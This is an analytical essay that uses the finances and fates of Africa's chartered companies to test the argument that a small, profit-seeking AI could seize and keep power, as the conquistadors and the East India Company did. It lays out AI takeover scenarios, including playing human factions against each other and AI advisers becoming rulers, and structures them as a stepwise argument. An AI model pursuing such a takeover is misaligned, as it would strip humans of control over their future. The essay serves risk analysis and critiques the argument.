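# Africa's chartered companies and the private-conquest analogy for profit-seeking AI

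## Chartered companies and the argument from private conquest to AI

A chartered company was a shareholder-owned firm to which a government granted rights, such as a monopoly on trade with a region or the power to govern a territory. Such firms, including the English East India Company, carried out much of England's and the Netherlands' overseas expansion between 1600 and 1800, and European governments used them again in the 1880s to claim land in Africa. The charter Cecil Rhodes obtained for his British South Africa Company in 1889 ran for an initial twenty-five years and allowed the company to make treaties and laws, acquire concessions and raise a police force, provided that it paid for the new colony's infrastructure. These powers made up a large part of sovereignty, which is the final authority to tax, judge, police and make war in a territory without a superior's permission. But no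 chartered company was fully sovereign, because the government that issued its charter could revoke it, as Britain did with the Royal Niger Company in 1899.

Governments liked the arrangement because it was cheap. According to the encyclopedia article *Chartered Companies, Africa*, private investors carried the commercial risk and the military expense, while the crown supplied authorization and political support. The Berlin Conference, which opened in 1884 to set rules for annexing African land, made the arrangement more attractive. Under Article 35 of the Berlin Act, a colonizing power had to prove "effective occupation", meaning real authority in the place, to have its claim recognized internationally. A company could provide the stations and police at its shareholders' expense, and Britain, Germany and Portugal all used companies this way. Many of these companies lost money and many ended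 up under state control, though how quickly and how badly varied.

Africa's chartered companies bear on a debate about artificial intelligence. Some writers on AI risk worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems hold, against human wishes, the power to decide what happens to humanity. A common objection is that no newcomer starting with few resources could do this. These writers respond by citing historical cases of private conquest, in which a firm or adventurer took territory on its own account rather than under state orders.

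### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, had heard colleagues say that to take over the world an entity needs more power than everyone else combined. On this view, it must either start as something like a major state or outgrow the rest of the world for a while. His blog post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) offered three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in 1519 with about 500 men, took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, and two years later led the final assault on the capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized the Inca emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, captured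 strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

Kokotajlo calls these cases of "non-state entities conquering states, so to speak", because Spain and Portugal sent some reinforcements but nothing close to a national war effort. The "so to speak" is needed because the cases fit the definition of private conquest unevenly. Cortés fits it well enough: his expedition was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Afonso hardly fits it, since he drew up his plan with the Portuguese king and had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. Kokotajlo also grants that Cortés and Pizarro may have won their first audiences only because they claimed to speak for a great state.

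He explains the conquests partly by technology and partly by diplomatic and strategic cunning, though he calls the second part a non-expert guess. Steel armor, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but he thinks the technological advantage was not overwhelming, because armored men could still die, gunpowder ran short, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. The conquistadors also found local factions to ally with and judged well when they could get away with breaking their word. He attributes this to experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa, whereas the people they attacked had never faced anything of the kind.

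If that is right, an AI would need roughly the advantage over its opponents that Cortés had over his, not miraculous technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. Better software for drone piloting, cyberwarfare, intelligence analysis or propaganda might provide that advantage. In one scenario Kokotajlo sketches, which involves no robots, people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers. Five years later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he stressed that the Spanish won both conquests despite fighting each other in the middle of them, so rivalry among AI systems might not protect humans.

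He hedged all this heavily, writing that he was no historian, that he had not studied the cases in detail, and that they do not prove anything about AI. He answered the charge that he had picked his cases by arguing that three such conquerors from one small region in one period could hardly be a coincidence, and that there had not been many failed attempts. He had not heard of Afonso on the morning he began writing, but he guessed that a third case must exist and went looking. His guess was a prediction of sorts, and it came true, but he was still searching for successes. A better test would start from a list of ventures compiled without regard to how they ended. The companies that governments chartered for Africa within a few years of one another come closer to such a list, which is a good reason to go through them one by one.

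### The objection from disease

The main criticism at the time concerned smallpox. Matthew Barnett, whom Kokotajlo credits with good pushback, drew on historians such as Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond to argue that Old World diseases mattered far more to the outcome than technology or strategy. In his account, epidemics killed a huge share of the population, and Cortés returned to face an Aztec army whose chain of command had collapsed. A small AI could not count on a similar epidemic to help it.

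Kokotajlo gave two answers. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, so it cannot be strictly necessary. In America, disease helped indirectly by weakening and disrupting the empires, but he thought it could not have reduced their strength by more than about 90 percent. A force that beat opponents who outnumbered it 10,000 to one would then still have overcome odds of 1,000 to one, so the lesson would survive in a weaker form. Barnett rejected this arithmetic, arguing that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses far more than nine-tenths of its power because it can no longer coordinate. He added that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports and that history has plenty of successful military campaigns. One reader proposed surveying societies that had suffered losses of this size, which would test the point directly.

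Kokotajlo once qualified his thesis with "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later withdrew the qualification, writing that he had read "three giant history books" and that his original claims were correct. The post does not name the books, so a reader cannot easily check what persuaded him. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after further reading, he also reported no change in his overall opinion. Afonso is an awkward example for this defense, because he is the conqueror whose success disease cannot explain but also the least private of the three. Showing that private conquest can succeed without an epidemic would require a different example.

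### The East India Company

A reader gave the example of Robert Clive in Bengal in a comment under the post. Drawing on Nick Robins's book *The Corporation that Changed the World*, the commenter wrote that the East India Company had sent Clive to set up a modest trading post, with instructions to keep out of local politics. Clive instead conspired with Mir Jafar, who commanded the army of Bengal's ruler, the Nawab. Mir Jafar and much of that army changed sides at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. The Company gained £2.5 million at once and Clive £234,000. The Company later gained the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes in the Mughal emperor's name. The commenter argued that a private individual, acting for a private corporation, had fought a battle that did much to found British power in India.

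This account leaves out that Clive had come to Bengal with an expedition to recover Calcutta, which the Nawab had captured in 1756, and that the emperor granted the *diwani* only in 1765, after more fighting. But Clive suits the argument better than the conquistadors do, because he worked for a firm with shareholders, nobody attributes his victory at Plassey to smallpox, and treachery inside the Nawab's army mattered more there than any advantage in weapons.

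Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history, has since made the comparison more widely known. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, he favored letting AIs own property and have a stake in human law, since AIs that gain from the existing order have a reason to keep it. But he said that this could end disastrously if people let the AIs "play us off each other." He said that the East India Company began as a genuine trading company, dealt with many provinces that had no single powerful leader, used one province's army against others, and eventually conquered the continent. He warned that a "similar thing could happen to human society." A few weeks later, in Torenberg, Smith and Patel's *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy* (2025), Patel again named this as his main worry.

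Patel therefore argued that people should instead play the AIs off against each other, with several competing developers whose models monitor one another, and that governments should share what they learn. He pointed out that the Incas did not know the Aztecs existed, and that by the time Manco Inca's rebels had worked out how to fight men on horses, it was too late. If Chinese officials caught an AI in a failed coup attempt, Patel would want them to tell the Americans, and vice versa.

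### The argument in steps

None of these writers set the analogy out formally. In its strongest form it runs roughly as follows.

1. Small private actors, with a tiny share of the world's wealth and soldiers, have seized large territories from the people who governed them.
2. They did it with a real but limited advantage in technology, organization and diplomacy, and by turning local powers against one another.
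3. A profit-seeking AI could have an advantage over people at least as great, and it would find them at least as divided.
4. So a profit-seeking AI could take power.
5. Private actors who seized territory could also keep it, paying for government out of what the territory yielded and holding off rivals, without a state to carry them.
6. A profit-seeking AI could do what they did in this respect too.
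7. So a profit-seeking AI could take power and keep it.

The record of the African companies threatens premise 5 because it casts doubt on whether a firm could hold on to a country and profit from it. It does little damage to the first two premises, since the companies did acquire territory, often a great deal of it. The conquistadors offer little support for premise 5 either, since Mexico and Peru became possessions of the Spanish crown, and Afonso lost his position when rivals in Portugal maneuvered against him. Premise 5 therefore rests mostly on a single case, the East India Company.

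The conclusion is also only that an AI could rule, not that it would want to. Patel argued about whether it would with two guests on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch, and Ege Erdil, whom Epoch had hired. Erdil conceded that if AIs came to do most of the world's work and agreed among themselves to take over, they could probably succeed. He doubted that they would try, and noted that the United States could easily invade Guatemala but does not. AIs that grew up inside the human economy would be hurt by wrecking its rules, he argued, and if they already received nearly all the income, they would gain little by seizing the rest. Patel answered that the East India Company could have gone on trading with the Mughals and took over anyway. Besiroglu added that war is wasteful, so the two sides would have reason to negotiate a settlement. This did not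 reassure Patel, because a hopelessly outmatched humanity might settle for "meager concessions" and lose control without a fight.

### Which kind of AI

"Profit-seeking AI" can mean three things, and the chartered companies bear on each differently. It might mean an AI developer whose human managers and shareholders use its technology to gain power over other people. This is the closest legal match to a chartered company, but the people in charge would be seeking the profit, and the worry is an old one about corporations. It might also mean an AI agent (a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction) that earns money for an owner. Like Clive, such an agent acts far from its principal, possibly against instructions, and the owner may be glad of the proceeds. Or it might mean an agent that gathers money and resources for itself, with no owner to satisfy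 or fall back on.

Kokotajlo's advisers who end up as rulers, and Patel's AIs that trade with one country and then the next, belong with the agents. From here on, the term means only an agent or group of agents that accumulates resources, either for an owner or for itself. Whether there is an owner matters for premise 5, because an owner can put in more money when a venture runs short, while an agent on its own has to find the money elsewhere.

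People can draw three different conclusions from the same facts about Africa. The first is that ruling a territory for profit works only while a state backs the ruler, so an AI without such backing would lose what it had seized. The second is that the companies struggled with the costs of employing people at a distance, most of which AI agents would escape. The third is that the companies' failures hurt shareholders but did not undo the conquests. When company rule ended in Northern Rhodesia in 1924, the British Colonial Office took over.

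## How long the African companies ruled, what they earned and who rescued them

People who cite Africa's chartered companies against the private-conquest analogy tend to say that the companies lost money, that governments rescued them, and that their rule ended within a decade. Each of these claims can be true of one company and false of its neighbor. A state rescue can be a loan or subsidy, military help, or a buy-out of the company's territory, and the difference matters because a government may buy out a company that is doing well. Several companies also outlasted their rule, handing over their territory and trading for decades afterward.

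The table covers six companies that Britain, Germany or Portugal entrusted with governing African land, and two comparison cases. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as a personal possession, with no shareholders. The companies of the French Congo held monopolies over land and produce but left most of the governing to French officials. The rows for the German company and the two comparison cases give only the commonly reported outline, without accounts to support it, so they are less reliable than the others. A dash marks a figure left out because it was unverified.

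| Company | Years of rule | Capital raised | Profits and dividends while ruling | State rescue | How rule ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial British East Africa | 1888–1895 (under 7) | — | Spent more than twice its income in 1892 | Buy-out | Surrendered its charter for £250,000 |
| German East Africa | 1885–1890 (about 6) | — | — | Military help, 1889 | Berlin took over the government; the firm went on trading |
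| Royal Niger | 1886–1899 (about 13) | About £1 million, in 1882 | Solvent, with reserves | Buy-out | Britain revoked the charter and paid £865,000; the firm went on trading |
| British South Africa | 1889–1923/24 (about 34) | Nearly £14.5 million, with loans and premiums | No dividend until 1924 | Military help, 1896–97; wartime loan, later cancelled; buy-out | £3.75 million in cash; the firm kept its mineral rights |
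| Mozambique | 1891–1942 (51) | About £1 million; one history gives £40,000 | — | Military help, 1902 and 1917 | Portugal did not renew the concession; the firm went on trading |
| Niassa | 1894–1929 (35) | £300,000 at the start | Unprofitable | Military help, from 1899 | Portugal refused an extension; no buy-out |
| *Leopold II's Congo state* | 1885–1908 (23) | No shares | Large rubber profits from the 1890s | Loans from Belgium | Belgium annexed it and took on its debts |
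| *French Congo concessions* | From 1899, for 30 years | — | Losses for most firms, profits for a few | — | Firms merged, failed or gave up land piecemeal |

### The two East African companies

The British government chartered the Imperial British East Africa Company in September 1888, with the shipowner William Mackinnon as its president. J. Forbes Munro (2003), in *A false dawn*, judges it the weakest of the three companies that Britain chartered for Africa in those years. The Royal Niger Company already had income from river trade, and the British South Africa Company had Rhodes's diamond money. Mackinnon had a loose group of shipping and trading partners whose main interests lay elsewhere, and his company had to govern a region where trade was small and no British business yet operated. By 1891 the company was in serious trouble, and in 1892 it spent £80,000 against an income of £35,000.

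Munro thinks the company kept going until 1895 only because it was hard to extricate from a political tangle it had helped to create. That year the government proposed a compromise, which the shareholders accepted at a special meeting. Under the terms the Spectator reported in March, the company surrendered its charter and nearly all its property for £250,000. Zanzibar, an island sultanate under British protection, paid £200,000 of this and recovered territory it had earlier made over to the company. Parliament paid the other £50,000, so British taxpayers covered only a fifth of the buy-out. The whole sum equaled about five and a half years of the company's losses at the 1892 rate.

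The directors protested that they had spent the money at the government's request and that Britain had gained its protectorate over Uganda as a result. The Spectator had some sympathy and thought the government had behaved roughly, probably because it feared setting a precedent for other companies. It also pointed out that nobody knew how to price a right to rule, or even whether an official's residence belonged to the shareholders or went with the office. The same difficulty arose again when the British South Africa Company gave up its territory.

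The German East Africa Company ruled for a slightly shorter time. Carl Peters, who had collected treaties from chiefs on the mainland opposite Zanzibar, obtained an imperial charter in February 1885. In 1888 the company took over the coastal towns under a lease from the Sultan of Zanzibar, and within weeks people on the coast rebelled. The company's own men could not hold the towns, so the German government sent an expedition under Hermann Wissmann in 1889. From January 1891 the government ran the colony itself, and the company continued as a trading and plantation business.

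### Thirty-four years without a dividend

The British South Africa Company ruled five times as long as the Imperial British East Africa Company. It received its charter in October 1889 and governed Southern Rhodesia until 1 October 1923, when the white settlers gained self-government. Its rule in Northern Rhodesia ended six months later.

It also raised far more money. According to *Europe and Africa*, a history that draws on the company's own report, the company's capital stood at £8,768,000 when Britain annexed the Rhodesias in September 1923. Counting debentures (loans from the public) and the premiums buyers had paid above the face value of their shares, it had raised nearly £14.5 million and spent it in Africa. It had never paid a dividend. On paper it still had investments, which it valued at £4.8 million, and land and mineral rights, which it entered at their cost of £5.1 million.

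Chitofiri (2021), in *When should we expect a reasonable return on our investment Mr Rhodes?*, traces the dispute over dividends through the records of the company's general meetings. The prospectus had warned investors to expect nothing for the first two years. At the first general meeting, in December 1891, a holder of 1,500 shares nevertheless asked when a dividend would come, and the other shareholders applauded him. Over the following decades, the directors asked shareholders for patience and more capital. Chitofiri concludes that the company made no profit between 1890 and 1923, and that only speculators in its shares gained.

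The company did not cover its costs over the charter as a whole, but it had begun to by the end. In the eighteen months to September 1923 its revenue exceeded its expenses by £307,000, and it had built up a credit balance of just over £1 million. In June 1924 it declared its first dividend, of less than 3 percent.

Private money kept the company going for most of that time. Besides the public's subscriptions, it needed repeated loans and grants from other companies in which Rhodes was involved. The British state played a smaller part. Its regular troops helped put down the Ndebele and Shona risings of 1896–97, and during the First World War it advanced the company nearly £2 million for military purposes.

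The terms on which the company's rule ended took five years to settle. *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy*, by the economic historians Klas Rönnbäck and Oskar Broberg (2022), reconstructs them from a director's papers. The company had always assumed that it owned all the unalienated land in Southern Rhodesia, meaning land that nobody had yet bought or been granted. In July 1918 the Privy Council, a body of senior advisers to the Crown, ruled that the company did not own this land and had only administered it as the government's agent. Because an agent can ask for its costs back, the ruling also let the company claim its administrative deficit, which is what it had spent on governing minus what it had collected in taxes, customs and fees.

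The British South Africa Company asked for almost £8 million. A commission under Lord Cave looked for hidden subsidies to deduct, such as land the company had sold below market price. In January 1921 it awarded £4,435,225, without interest and payable only once the company's rule had ended. The following year South Africa offered £6,215,000 for the company's railway and land rights if Southern Rhodesia joined the Union, but the settlers voted against joining. Britain then paid the company £3.75 million in cash on the day the new government took office, and dropped its claim to repayment of its wartime advance. If Britain could have collected that debt, the settlement was worth nearly £5.75 million to the company, more than Cave had awarded.

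Comparing the company's deficit in administering Southern Rhodesia with the £14.5 million it raised gives a rough idea of how much of the shareholders' money went on government. The share is about three-tenths on Cave's figure and a little over half on the company's own. Either way, a large part of the money went into railways, mines and land that had yet to pay, so the expense of government only partly explains why shareholders waited 34 years.

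The company used more than half of the cash to cut its share capital by a quarter. It kept 4 million acres in Southern Rhodesia, 2.5 million in the northeast, a forty-year half interest in the land of the northwest, and the mineral rights in both territories. Its share price doubled in the year after its rule ended. After the copper mines of Northern Rhodesia opened in the late 1920s and 1930s, the royalties made the company very profitable, and it survived until the 1960s.

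The company's title to that copper was shaky. African Economic History Network's *Regulatory capture in the British Empire*, a summary of research by Rönnbäck and Kondwani Ngoma, reports that British officials privately called the company's claims "dubious". One king had supposedly signed away mineral rights in parts of the Copperbelt where he had no authority. The government still upheld the claims, partly because mining companies had already invested large sums relying on them. The company's profitable decades therefore came after it had stopped governing, and depended on property rights that the government chose to defend.

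### A solvent company on the Niger

The Royal Niger Company is the clearest exception to the usual summary. George Goldie merged the competing British traders on the river in 1879 and asked for a charter in 1881. William Gladstone's government refused, in part because the firm had too little capital to pay for a colonial administration. In 1882 Goldie formed a new company with about £1 million from investors. He fought a two-year price war against his rivals and had bought them all out by October 1884. Britain granted the charter in July 1886.

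The companies' finances differed partly because Goldie had a working trade and a monopoly before he had a country to run, whereas Mackinnon and Rhodes took territory hoping a business would follow. The charter then protected Goldie's monopoly. He had promised to respect free trade on the river, but his company's high tariffs and license fees drove competitors away, and its treaties with local leaders obliged their people to trade only with it. The company stayed solvent and built up considerable reserves.

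Britain revoked the Royal Niger Company's charter in 1899 because a private company could not compete with the state-backed French and German protectorates next to it, and took over the territory on 1 January 1900. The government paid £865,000, more than three times what Mackinnon's shareholders had received. The company was not failing, so this was a buy-out rather than a rescue. It dropped "Royal" from its name and went on trading. In 1929 it became part of the United Africa Company, which later belonged to Unilever. The only military help on record came in 1879, before the charter, when a Royal Navy ship helped beat off an attack on the company's station at Onitsha.

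### Portugal's companies and the two Congos

The companies that lasted longest were those of Portugal, the poorest colonizing power. Debt payments took nearly 45 percent of the government's revenue in 1890–91, and in June 1892 it in effect declared itself bankrupt. It could not afford to occupy northern and central Mozambique, so it handed large parts of the country to companies that raised their money mainly abroad.

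The Mozambique Company received a fifty-year concession in 1891. It had the exclusive right to collect taxes in its territory and paid none itself for the first 25 years, while Portugal was to receive 7.5 percent of its profits and 10 percent of its shares. The company relied largely on taxation and forced labor, working some of the laborers on its own plantations and leasing others to nearby estates. Its charter obliged it to keep order, but it could not do so when people rebelled in 1902 and 1917, and both times Portugal had to mount an expensive intervention. The company still governed until 1942, when Portugal let the concession lapse, after which it stayed on in farming and commerce. The evidence on its profits is too thin to say whether its shareholders did well.

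The Niassa Company, farther north, was even weaker and lasted 35 years. Neil-Tomlinson (1977), in *The Nyassa Chartered Company*, traces its weakness to the financiers who controlled it. At first the company could not raise the £10,000 deposit it owed the Portuguese government. The government lowered the deposit to £2,000, and the company's bill of exchange for that sum bounced. Until 1898 the directors were mainly interested in speculation, and the company's influence was limited to a few points on the coast. It began to conquer the interior in 1899, with 300 Portuguese soldiers and 2,800 colonial troops that Portugal's administration supplied. The railway meant to make the territory profitable would have cost about £3 million, ten times the company's starting capital.

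By 1909 the directors had given up on developing the land and were supplying migrant workers to South African mines instead. The mines stopped taking men from that far north in 1913. In the company's last years, its British chairman repeatedly claimed that investors had put in £200,000 in 1918, but nobody in the territory could explain where the money had gone. Neil-Tomlinson found that the parent firm had raised £190,000 that year but passed on only £20,000.

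The company was left with the hut tax. In 1927 the tax was 50 escudos a year, more than three months' wages for a laborer earning 15 escudos a month. Portugal refused to extend the charter, and the company closed in 1929, reportedly with debts of more than £1 million and assets of about £75,000. Nobody bought it out. It had lost money and depended on Portuguese soldiers, yet it outlasted the Royal Niger Company by more than twenty years.

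Leopold's Congo state borrowed heavily from Belgium around 1890, then made him rich by forcing people to collect wild rubber. Belgium annexed it in 1908 after an international outcry over the violence, took on its debts and voted the king a further payment. In 1899 France, hoping for similar returns, divided most of its own Congo territory among some forty companies on thirty-year terms, but most of them lost money.

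### Counting the cases

Four of the six companies lost money, with qualifications. The Imperial British East Africa Company ran a heavy deficit, and the Niassa Company never became profitable. The German company is commonly reported to have lost money too. The British South Africa Company lost money for most of its rule but was earning a surplus when its rule ended. The Royal Niger Company made money, and the Mozambique Company can't be counted either way.

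Whether a company was rescued depends on what counts as rescue. Four companies received military help while under charter: Portugal sent soldiers to help both of its companies, Germany sent an expedition to East Africa, and British troops fought in Rhodesia. Only the British South Africa Company received a substantial loan. Britain arranged buy-outs of all three of its companies. Every company on the list was therefore rescued in some sense, but only in the two East African cases did the state step in because the company could no longer govern, and then stay. Portugal put down the risings in the Mozambique Company's territory and then left the company in charge.

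Only two of the six companies ruled for under a decade, and they are the same two that fit the rest of the usual summary. That summary fairly describes East Africa between 1885 and 1895, but it describes the other companies poorly. The evidence for the German company is the thinnest, and without that company the summary fits only one case in five.

Losing money was also a poor predictor of how long a company ruled. The British South Africa and Niassa companies disappointed their investors for more than three decades, while the solvent Royal Niger Company stopped governing after thirteen years. Four of the six companies stopped governing because a government revoked their powers, declined to extend them or agreed to hand them to settlers, not because the money had run out that year. An unprofitable company could keep ruling as long as someone lent to it or it could squeeze a little more tax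 out of the people it ruled.

Four of the six companies survived after their rule ended. The Imperial British East Africa Company practically ceased to exist when it surrendered its charter, and the Niassa Company closed when Portugal refused to renew its charter.

### What investors earned

Company accounts show whether a firm made a profit, but whether its shares were a good investment also depends on their price. The best evidence on investors' returns is Rönnbäck and Broberg's larger project, described in the University of Gothenburg's *Imperial Profits*. They built a database of companies that operated in Africa and were listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1869 and 1969. They then calculated each year's total return, which is the change in the share price plus the dividend, divided by the price at the start of the year. This is the standard method in financial history, and it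 lets them compare a Rhodesian share with, say, one in a Swedish railway.

The British South Africa Company paid no dividends under its charter, so shareholders' returns in that period depended entirely on the share price. The price peaked at more than £8 in 1895, stood between £1.50 and £2 in early 1910, and fell to 10 shillings (£0.50) in October 1921. An investor who bought at the peak and sold at the 1921 low lost about 94 percent. One who bought in early 1910 and sold at the same low lost between two-thirds and three-quarters, and wartime inflation made the real loss larger. Rönnbäck and Broberg describe the shares as a terrible investment during company rule, but find a very high real return over the more than forty years of trading that followed.

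Charters in general gave investors no lasting advantage. *Imperial Profit*, a chapter of Rönnbäck and Broberg's 2019 book *Capital and Colonialism*, tests whether several imperial policies and institutions, including the use of chartered companies, affected returns. It concludes that they affected returns for a while but did not produce a higher average over the whole period.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Their estimates for Africa as a whole match earlier estimates well. Their study of South Africa, *All that Glitters is not Gold* (2018), covers 453 companies and finds substantially lower returns than some earlier researchers had claimed. The average for chartered companies, however, covers only a handful of firms and largely reflects the results of one, Rhodes's British South Africa Company, which was much larger than the rest. It was at first the largest firm in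 their sample for Central and Southern Africa, and its weight shrank only as more companies joined the exchange.

The method also misses money that never passed through the share price. A promoter could sell a concession to his own company, collect fees from it, or sell his shares in a boom. Neil-Tomlinson makes a similar point about the Niassa Company, noting that the British firms behind it clearly made no profit, but that their Board of Trade filings don't show what individuals may have made by underhand dealing. Part of the older literature on Rhodesia holds that the company enriched Rhodes and other leading investors. If so, a venture can enrich the people running it even when it is a disaster for its shareholders. This may matter for an AI agent that handles an owner's money.

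### What six companies can show

Six companies are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. Even if they were independent draws from a larger population of companies that might have ruled, two early endings out of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 78 percent (the exact 95 percent interval). They were not independent, because three European governments made all the grants within about eight years, to promoters who watched and copied one another, and the First World War hit several of the companies at once.

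The territories were also not a fair sample of colonies. Governments used companies to avoid spending their own money, so the companies probably got land with worse prospects than average. The choice of companies matters too. The list omits the Zambezia Company, which received a concession from Portugal in the same year as the two Portuguese companies included. It also omits companies outside Africa, such as the British chartered company that governed North Borneo from 1881 to 1946, longer than any company listed.

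Even six companies can be enough to refute a universal claim, since that takes only one good counterexample. The Mozambique Company's 51 years of rule refute the claim that no company could hold African territory for long, and the Royal Niger Company refutes the claim that none could stay solvent while doing so. Neither case gives much support to premise 5 of the argument from private conquest, which requires rulers with no state behind them. All six companies governed with a state's permission, so comparing them cannot show how a company without it would have fared.

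## The view that rule for profit depends on a state

An explanation of why Africa's chartered companies struggled might show how a private ruler would fare without a charter, if it identifies something that any private ruler would need. The political scientists Phillips and Sharman (2020) offer the most developed explanation in *Outsourcing Empire*. They follow chartered companies across three centuries and several continents to explain why some succeeded as rulers while others failed. Their article of the same year, *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, gives a shorter version.

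Phillips and Sharman study the company-state, a term they take from the historian Philip Stern for a firm that trades for profit and also makes war, treaties and law. They write about the history of international relations, and no known author has used their findings to argue about AI. The inference from Africa's companies to AI is therefore a reconstruction, and Phillips and Sharman might not endorse it.

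### What the early companies paid for themselves

Phillips and Sharman begin with how weak European states were around 1600. Rulers wanted a share of Asian and American trade, but they could rarely pay for distant fleets or control officials overseas. England was the first major power to set up a permanent public debt, and it did so only in 1694. So rulers gave merchants a monopoly and the right to use force, and left them to bear the risk.

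Merchants on long routes needed protection from pirates, bandits and local rulers, which they could either hire or supply themselves. The English East India Company and its Dutch counterpart (the VOC) supplied their own. By 1650 the VOC had 150 ships and 15,000 men, according to a review by the historian Linda Colley in the London Review of Books. One of its early governors-general held that arms had to protect the trade and that its profits had to pay for the arms. As long as the trade earned more than the arms cost, no government had to subsidize either.

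The company-states also had more patient investors. Merchants had traditionally pooled their money for one voyage at a time, and each was liable for losses up to everything he owned. A company-state had permanent capital that was legally separate from its owners' property, so it could keep operating after losing a fleet.

Distance was harder to deal with. The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in what is now Canada, wrote to its agents that London was too far away to judge their affairs and that it had to rely on their discretion. It also tried to keep them honest with bonuses, systematic accounts, searches of its supply ships and the interception of private letters. The East India Company let its employees also trade on their own account. Phillips and Sharman contrast this with Portugal's royal administration in Asia, whose officials served three-year terms, had no stake in the king's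 revenue and diverted much of it to themselves.

A company could strike bargains that a king's envoy could not, because it had no royal dignity to protect. The East India Company became a formal subordinate of the Mughal emperor, who ruled most of India. Before 1750 it rarely had more than a thousand soldiers there, and local rulers generally refused to let it build forts. The Hudson's Bay Company bought nearly all its furs from indigenous suppliers. A company that misjudged its position could lose it quickly, as in 1727, when the West African kingdom of Dahomey expelled the English Royal African Company from its fort at Whydah with little trouble.

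The early companies cost their home governments little but relied on governments all the same. The home state kept rival merchants out of their trade. A local empire kept order around their trading posts, and Phillips and Sharman count the decay of such empires in the eighteenth century among the things that ruined the arrangement. They also say that the company-states stayed viable only while their home states were too weak to do the companies' work themselves. "Rule for profit depends on a state" is a loose summary of their view. More exactly, a company could rule for profit when some state permitted it and no state was strong enough to want to replace it.

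### Why the revivals did worse

From the mid-eighteenth century, some company-states conquered large territories, and the cost of armies and administration grew faster than their income. For most of the century, the VOC spent more on governing its territories than it earned from trade, and it was bankrupt by 1800. Phillips and Sharman argue that companies could run sea routes and trading ports at a profit, but struggled to do so once they governed large populations. Meanwhile, European states learned to govern at a distance. They recruited salaried officials by examination, and they suppressed piracy, so merchants no longer needed private navies.

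When governments turned back to companies in the 1880s, some copied the old charters word for word. Phillips and Sharman call the results "disappointing" at best. They say the German companies and the Imperial British East Africa Company soon folded, while the British South Africa Company and the Niassa Company kept going at a loss. According to a review of their book in the journal Connections, their explanation is that governments wanted capitalists to pay for empire but would not share the rights of war, rule and diplomacy with companies that depended on them entirely for money.

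By the late nineteenth century the companies had also lost standing, and many people thought company rule embarrassing and probably corrupt. Colley repeats the story of a former vice-admiral who took charge of Germany's New Guinea Company and was deeply offended when naval officers refused to salute him because he now worked for a private firm.

This explanation fits the African companies only in part. The Royal Niger Company was solvent, the Mozambique Company ruled for 51 years, and neither appears among the article's examples of failure. The companies' capital also came from private investors, so they did not depend entirely on governments for money.

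The claim that governments withheld real powers has a similar problem. The historian J. S. Galbraith, writing in the Central Africa Historical Association's *Rhodesian History* (1970), describes the British South Africa Company as "an engine without brakes or governor." Its charter provided for controls that the Colonial Office never exercised. In 1893 Leander Starr Jameson, who ran the territory for Rhodes, went to war with the Ndebele kingdom without specific instructions even from Rhodes. He did, however, have to invent Ndebele regiments threatening the settlers to justify the war to the imperial authorities. Two years later he led a failed armed raid into the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic. Rhodes and Jameson lost control of the company because of the raid, but the company kept its charter for more than 25 years afterward.

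Lord Olivier, a Colonial Office official at the time, later wrote that "short of revoking the charter, it could do nothing." Britain could therefore end the company's rule but had little say in how it governed.

### Four causes of failure

The companies' troubles sort roughly into four causes, though most companies suffered from more than one.

In a territory with little trade, a company spends money for years before it earns any. The early company-states could cover those years with income from an established trade. The Niassa Company had no such trade and too little capital to build its railway, so it lived off the labor and taxes of the people in its territory.

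The British South Africa Company lacked a tax base that could meet the cost of rule. It raised a great deal of capital, but Galbraith finds that administering and opening up the country soon used up its ready money. The company hoped for gold, but Giovanni Arrighi, whom Galbraith quotes, thought it overestimated the country's minerals for about fifteen years. Its other asset was land, which it used as payment because it was short of cash. It gave Sir John Willoughby 600,000 acres on condition that he raise £50,000 to develop them, but officials did not hold him or others to such terms for fear of damaging the country's prospects. William Milton, who came to sort out the administration in 1896, complained that no land of any value was left for immigrants. The company had therefore given away much of the land it might have sold to settlers, and fewer settlers meant fewer people to tax at European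 rates.

*Too few soldiers and workers.* The German East Africa Company could not hold its coastal towns without an expedition from Berlin. Rhodes and Jameson speculated that Ndebele men might come to work peacefully in the mines and on white farms, but thought it unlikely while the kingdom kept its army. A company that needed workers might therefore have to win a war first. Staffing was already a problem in the seventeenth century, when six of every ten men the Royal African Company sent out died in their first year. The evidence that labor shortages ruined any of the companies of the 1880s is weaker than the evidence for the other causes.

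*A state could withdraw the company's authority.* The Royal Niger Company had capital, revenue and reserves, but it could not refuse when Britain ended its rule. Its directors and shareholders lived under British law, and it relied on Britain to keep France and Germany from claiming the river. Better management would not have removed this weakness, which is the only one of the four causes that could end the rule of a company that was doing well.

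### What follows for AI

This objection is to premise 5 of the argument from private conquest, which is that private actors who seized territory could also keep it without a state's support. Seizing territory can be cheap, but holding it costs money every year. A ruler needs funds for the years when a territory costs more than it yields, soldiers to put down rebellions, and nearby powers that either consent to its rule or are too weak to end it. Africa's chartered companies got most of these from governments. When a government stepped in or withdrew its permission, the company stopped ruling, whatever its shareholders wanted. A profit-seeking AI that seized territory against the wishes of governments would have no such help, so it could take power, as step 4 of the argument concludes, and then lose it.

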